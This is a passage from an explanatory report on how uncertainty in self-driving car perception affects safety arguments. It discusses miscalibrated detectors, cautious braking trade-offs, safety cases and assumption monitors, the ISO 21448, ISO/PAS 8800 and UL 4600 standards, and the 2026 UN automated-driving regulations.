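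Designers can choose a planner or tracker that tolerates poor estimates. Suppose two trackers each fail on 5% of objects when the detector's confidence is well calibrated. When it is badly calibrated, one fails on 50% and the other on 10%. If the system may fail on at most 8% of objects overall, the first tracker meets that limit only if the detector is badly calibrated for at most about 7% of objects, while the second meets it at up to 60%. The runway study derives requirements this way, weighting the failure rate under each condition by how often the condition occurs. It found that the tracker that treated the detector's confidence as accurate was the most sensitive to bad calibration.

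Better planning cannot compensate for a detector that fails to give a warning. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the onboard detector flagged only 61% of objects from new categories as possibly unknown. Its reported position uncertainty correlated with the actual error at 0.41, so it was informative on average but unreliable for any single object.

### The cost of caution

Needless hard braking is dangerous. Uber used a one-second delay to try to avoid it, but the delay also postponed the response to real emergencies.

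A milder response lets a car react to weaker evidence. Suppose we assign a loss of 100 units to hitting a pedestrian, 1 to braking hard, because the car may be hit from behind, and 0.05 to slowing gently. Suppose also that braking hard always avoids the pedestrian and that slowing gently halves the expected loss from hitting one. If *p* is the probability that a pedestrian is there, the expected loss is 100*p* for carrying on, 0.05 + 50*p* for slowing gently and 1 for braking hard. Slowing gently is best when *p* is between 0.1% and 1.9%. If the car could only carry on or brake hard, it would carry on whenever *p* was below 1% and brake hard whenever it was above.

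After the Tempe crash, Uber reported that removing the delay had not increased false emergency braking. At the time, it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about faster roads.

Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that stops in a freeway lane or on a railway crossing creates a new hazard, and one that stops in a narrow street may block an ambulance. An aircraft about to land cannot stop, so the runway software advises the pilot whether to land.

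Bansal and colleagues let the car try to drive around an obstacle before it resorts to stopping. The verified channel sends the obstacle's position to the planner, which proposes a new path, and the car brakes only if that path fails the safety check. In a separate simulation, cars completed 29 of 39 runs this way. The method worked when the planner began changing lanes before the car reached the zone where the fallback would brake. But changing lanes requires knowing that the next lane is free, so a car that does so depends more on its perception than one that brakes.

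## How far uncertainty can support a safety argument

A car that slows down whenever its perception is uncertain may still be too dangerous to sell. Before release, its manufacturer has to make a safety argument, also called a safety case. This is a structured document in which engineers claim that the system is acceptably safe, state their assumptions and present their evidence. Auditors or a government authority may then review it.

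### An argument for a pedestrian detector

Suppose engineers claim that a detector for city driving misses at most 0.5% of the pedestrians it should detect. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd divide such an argument into five parts, which cover the specification, the data, the design, the test results and what happens after release. A small version might look like this:

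| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover everything relevant on these streets | A list of known triggering conditions | People on the streets resemble those on the list |
| The test images are a fair sample, correctly labeled | Counts by light, weather and place; a second check of some labels | The streets stay as they were during recording |
| The design limits the harm from misses | Tests of a lidar that checks the camera | The two sensors rarely fail together |
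| The detector meets the 0.5% limit | 290 misses among 100,000 pedestrians | The car's computer gives the same results as the test computer |
| The company will find and fix new problems | A plan for monitoring the fleet | The cars record enough to reveal a miss |

A safety argument can fail because an assumption is false, the evidence is poor, or the evidence does not support the claim. For example, a correctly measured miss rate per image does not show that the car detects people in time, since misses can persist from one image to the next. Burton and Herd adopt a proposal by Hawkins and others that engineers write a separate confidence argument. For each weak point, this argument sets out the grounds for believing the claim, the remaining doubts, and the reasons those doubts are small enough to accept.

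Burton and Herd tried this on a pedestrian detector. They found potentially severe uncertainty in the first claim, because nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like. One remedy is to simplify the requirement so that the system must detect every obstacle, not just pedestrians. They also examined the claim that an out-of-distribution detector reduces the risk. To support it, engineers have to define which inputs count as unfamiliar, measure how many of them the detector catches, and show that unfamiliar inputs cause a relevant share of the failures. Because the definition is uncertain and the inputs are rare, Burton and Herd recommend artificial test images and targeted experiments.

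### When a detector is acceptably safe

The ideal would be a detector *M* that gives an acceptable output for every input within the stated operating conditions. Since real detectors make errors, Burton and Herd require only that acceptable outputs be frequent enough. Their condition amounts to

Σ *p*(*i*) × *g*(*i*) ≥ *AC*.

The sum covers all inputs *i* that satisfy the assumptions about the environment and the rest of the system. The probability that the car encounters input *i* under those assumptions is *p*(*i*), and *g*(*i*) is 1 if the output meets the guarantee and 0 if it doesn't. The acceptance criterion, *AC*, is 99.5% in this example.

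Engineers can work out *g*(*i*) for a labeled test image, but they never fully know *p*(*i*), because it depends on how often every combination of weather, light, road and behavior occurs, and these frequencies change. The estimated failure rate is the share of test cases that fail, with every case counted equally. Burton and Herd call the difference between this estimate and the failure rate on the road the assurance gap. Not knowing the size of this gap creates assurance uncertainty, which is doubt about the safety argument itself.

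Two conditions are enough to show the problem. Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night, and that 10% of the pedestrians in the tests appear at night. The overall miss rate is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%, well within the limit. The same detector gives different results as the share changes:

| Share of pedestrians encountered at night | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|
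| 10%, as in the tests | 0.29% |
| 21% | 0.50% |
| 30% | 0.67% |
| 50% | 1.05% |

A company that adds late-night service could exceed the limit without changing its software. The 95% confidence interval from the tests, 0.26% to 0.32%, does not account for this risk because it is valid only if the mix of day and night stays the same.

If the company knows the new share, it can recalculate the miss rate. But "night" also covers a range of conditions. The 2% might be an average of 1% on lit streets and 11% on unlit ones, with a tenth of night-time pedestrians on unlit streets. If the company expands to a suburb where half of night-time pedestrians are on unlit streets, the miss rate at night rises to 6% and the overall rate to 0.69%, even though the share of night driving is still 10%. Engineers can divide the conditions further, but each narrower condition may still include differences that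 affect the miss rate.

Untested conditions are even harder to account for. If the detector missed every pedestrian in those conditions and 0.29% of pedestrians elsewhere, it would stay within the limit only if untested conditions made up less than about 0.21% of encounters, or one in 475. The Good–Turing method could estimate this share, but only if future streets resemble past ones.

### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

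More testing may not reveal a false assumption if the tests depend on it too. Poddey and colleagues call the result a misleading argument and consider it much more harmful than missing evidence. Engineers can see when evidence is missing, but a passed test gives them a reason to stop looking for the false assumption.

Suppose a company's labeling guide describes pedestrians as upright people, so its staff draw no box around someone crouching to tie a shoe. A detector trained on these labels learns to ignore crouching people. The test images are labeled using the same guide, so ignoring a crouching person counts as correct and detecting one as a false alarm.

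Bayes' rule shows how little such a test is worth. Say the engineers are 80% confident that the detector finds people in any posture, and that a detector with this ability always passes. If somebody else labeled the test images without the guide, a detector that lacks the ability might pass only 10% of the time. A pass would then raise the engineers' confidence to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 98%.

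When tested against the company's own labels, a detector that lacks the ability might pass 95% of the time, in which case the same calculation gives only 81%. Engineers who don't realize that their labels share the assumption will still report 98%.

A system can also be safe for a reason its engineers don't know about. They may believe a car's camera works in the dark when it depends on street lamps. The car will perform well until a city starts switching its lamps off at midnight. Poddey and colleagues consider this kind of luck especially risky when a system is only just acceptable, because a small change can make it unsafe without anyone noticing.

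### Checking assumptions after release

Poddey and colleagues propose a remedy in which engineers first write down every assumption and give evidence for it. Engineers then define measurements, called assumption monitors, that show whether the assumptions still hold during development and after release. They also decide in advance what the system will do if an assumption fails. It may be able to return to normal operation, or it may have to limit what it does, for example by coming to a safe stop.

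In the night-driving example, a monitor could count the pedestrians a fleet encounters after dark. If the true share rose to 30%, about 300 of the next 1,000 pedestrians would appear at night, give or take 28. That range is clearly above the 21% share at which the miss rate reaches its limit, so the company could restrict night service within days. Counting misses directly would be much harder, because a car does not record the people it fails to detect.

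Monitors should not have the same blind spots as the system they check. If a camera's night vision is in doubt, a clock is a more reliable way to tell whether it is night, and a light meter would have revealed the dependence on street lamps. As a second barrier, Poddey and colleagues add constraints that keep the system away from dangerous states even if an assumption fails, such as a speed limit that always lets the car stop within the distance its sensors can reliably cover.

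Engineers can monitor only the assumptions they know they have made. Before electric scooters existed, for example, nobody would have listed their absence as an assumption. Poddey and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous behavior will escape both tests and monitors, and that a company will discover it only through serious harm that its existing model of the system does not explain. They therefore also want companies to investigate unexpected minor incidents.

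If observations confirm the assumptions behind the safety argument, Burton and Herd would allow the company to relax restrictions on where the system operates, after repeating the safety analysis. If observations contradict those assumptions, the company may have to restrict the system further or withdraw it until its engineers can make a new argument.

### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence an entire safety argument deserves. Burton and Herd list three approaches. These approaches are easiest to compare on a small argument, such as one whose top claim is true only if the test images are representative and the detector passed its tests for valid reasons.

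Bayesian methods give each claim a probability. If engineers are 80% confident in the claim about the images and 95% confident in the claim about the tests, and the two claims are independent, their confidence in the top claim is 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. If the engineers don't know how the claims depend on each other, that confidence can be anywhere from 75% to 80%.

**Dempster–Shafer methods**, from evidence theory, allow engineers to leave some belief unassigned. Engineers might assign 60% to the images being representative and 10% to their not being representative, and leave 30% unassigned. For the tests, the figures might be 90%, 2% and 8%. The evidence then gives the top claim 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% support. If all the unassigned belief turned out to favor the claim, the figure would be 0.9 × 0.98 = 88%. The range from 54% to 88% shows how much the engineers don't know, which can't be seen from the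 single figure of 76%.

Engineers using eliminative methods list the reasons why a claim might be false, try to rule them out, and report how many they have eliminated, such as eight out of ten. This does not mean 80% confidence, since the two remaining doubts could be trivial or enough to defeat the claim. If someone thinks of another doubt, the result drops to eight out of eleven, even though the detector is no worse and the engineers know more.

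Burton and Herd object that all of these calculations need reliable confidence values for the parts of the argument, but those values are uncertain and subjective. Small differences in judgment can have a large effect. If an argument needs 20 independent claims to be true, 99% confidence in each gives 82% overall, but 95% in each gives only 36%. Nobody can tell whether confidence in a claim such as "the images are representative" should be 95% or 99%. The eliminative method avoids probabilities, but engineers must still judge when they have ruled out a doubt, and they can't list doubts they haven't thought of.

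The calculations are more useful for deciding what to work on. In the Bayesian example, raising confidence in the images from 80% to 90% increases total confidence from 76% to 86%, while raising confidence in the tests from 95% to 99% increases it only to 79%. Working on the images would still help more if the original figures were somewhat wrong. A rule that permits release at 90% confidence would be much harder to defend, because engineers could meet it by being slightly more optimistic about each claim.

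### Proof and acceptable risk

The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world. Traditional safety calculations use the failure probabilities of components such as brakes and engines. A perception system must also estimate its own uncertainty so that the controller can act cautiously. Dietterich considers this problem solved for randomness in familiar situations, but not for epistemic uncertainty, which in his use of the term includes recognizing novel inputs. Novelty detectors work only if their features separate the unfamiliar from the familiar, and he believes nobody can guarantee that for objects not yet seen. Proving safety would require perfect knowledge of epistemic uncertainty, which is impossible.

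Garov and Chaudhuri's theorems support the central step by showing that no detector can reliably recognize novelties without restrictions on what they look like. Dietterich is more optimistic about familiar situations than the evidence supports, because detectors can be well calibrated on average and still be badly overconfident in a familiar condition such as night.

His argument also assumes that a system must recognize its own ignorance to be safe, which is not always true. A lidar channel that provably detects any stationary obstacle above a certain height can stop the car for a mattress without classifying the mattress as unusual. But the proof relies on assumptions that an open environment can violate. Dietterich accepts such conditional proofs. He suggests stating their assumptions openly and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce them.

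Safety engineers reply that safety arguments have never required proof. Poddey and colleagues call a system valid if it poses no unreasonable risk, and say that no complex system in an open context will ever be free of risk. Nolte and colleagues want manufacturers to show that the remaining risk is acceptable by society's standards. Burton and Herd's condition also allows some failures, as long as they are rare enough.

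This reply is right about the standard, but to show that a risk is acceptable, a manufacturer still needs a credible upper limit on it, and that limit has to include situations nobody has foreseen. In the pedestrian example, the engineers need grounds for believing that untested conditions make up less than one encounter in 475, though they don't need to know every such condition. They may have good grounds on a fixed shuttle route, but for a robotaxi entering a new city, the figure would be largely a judgment. Burton and Herd therefore recommend restricting the environment to compensate for the remaining doubt. They cite earlier work in which engineers made a convincing safety argument for a learned function, but that function was simple, and the engineers could determine the relevant properties of its surroundings with high certainty.

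The acceptable level of risk is also uncertain. Poddey and colleagues write that the risk people tolerate changes and depends partly on the cause. People may accept a death from a random hardware fault more readily than one from a systematic error shared by every car of the same model. Which harms should count is also debatable. Nolte and colleagues note that many standards cover only physical injury, whereas broader definitions include harms such as obstructing emergency crews.

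### What the industry's standards require

Under ISO 21448, developers must set acceptance criteria for each safety goal and use those criteria to derive requirements for parts such as perception. The criteria can be numerical, such as an acceptable accident rate. They also cover the risk from unknown scenarios, and developers must keep checking that risk after release.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies these ideas to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard. It covers models that are not fully defined by human knowledge, including learned detectors but not software that only follows fixed rules. Developers must monitor the AI's performance throughout its life. They must also start with safety requirements for the whole vehicle, but Nolte and colleagues criticize the specification for giving no specific method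 for connecting those requirements to measures of a model's performance. An engineer may therefore know that a detector finds 99% of pedestrians without knowing whether that makes the car safe enough.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, centers on the safety case. Developers must have the case independently assessed. They must also define safety performance indicators, which measure during operation whether the case's claims still hold, much as assumption monitors do. UL 4600 sets no passing score for perception or for the vehicle as a whole, so developers have to justify their own limits.

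### The new United Nations rules

Governments have begun to adopt the same approach. In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), approved two sets of rules for automated driving, now UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. One committee adopted the first and another established the second, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules.

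Neither UN Regulation No. 185 nor the Global Technical Regulation automatically binds manufacturers everywhere. A United Nations notice (2026), dated July 30, gives the countries that belong to the 1958 agreement six months to object to Regulation No. 185. As of December 2026, the regulation is not yet in force, but it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of those countries object. The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a separate 1998 agreement. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member of that agreement is expected to begin incorporating the rules into national law, but can notify the World Forum that it is unable to do so.

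UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible and that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor its performance after release. The audits matter because monitoring depends on people as well as software. Dietterich warns that budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover in the team that maintains a system often threaten its safety more than new kinds of events do.

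*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, finds no quantitative performance requirements in the January draft of the global rules. For example, the draft requires a vehicle to detect and respond to relevant objects but does not specify a detection rate. Manufacturers must describe the operational design domain, support their claims with simulation, track tests and road tests, and report safety-relevant events. An authority can demand further tests if it doubts the evidence. A manufacturer could use calibrated uncertainty estimates as part of its evidence, but by this account the draft mandates no particular technology.

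Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organization, told NHTSA that this approach needs firmer checks. The draft requires vehicles to be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and Consumer Reports wants regulators to define how they will measure this. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so without independent review, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". Consumer Reports also wants companies to report the miles their automated systems drive, because crash counts alone cannot show how safe a system is. In its December 2024 survey, 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles, and another 20% somewhat supported it.

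These criticisms are strong where uncertainty is greatest. A company that has spent years on a system is in a poor position to judge which of its assumptions might be false, and an outside reviewer is more likely to spot a misleading argument. A vision test could set a minimum standard for known conditions, but it would have the same limits as any other set of test cases.

Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not adopt the UN text as law. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, may add chapters on safety cases and monitoring after release, and is accepting comments until July 31, 2027, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative told the UN working party in January that China is preparing national rules that are based on the UN draft but more detailed (session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026).

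Regulators are still working out how to assess and monitor these systems. In a paper dated September 30, 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no corresponding assessment provision. The European Commission has proposed indicators that could warn of crashes before they occur. It tested how well such measures distinguish crashes from normal driving, using a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a random crash as more dangerous than a random piece of normal driving about 88% of the time, and time to collision did so about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a car can calculate either measure only for objects it has detected.

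A shift to end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task from perception to decision, may make such monitoring harder. Japan has asked the UN group to consider these systems and is concerned that investigators will struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause. Such a model may also have no separate list of objects, so engineers would lack the stated positions and classes that most methods of quantifying perceptual uncertainty are designed to check.
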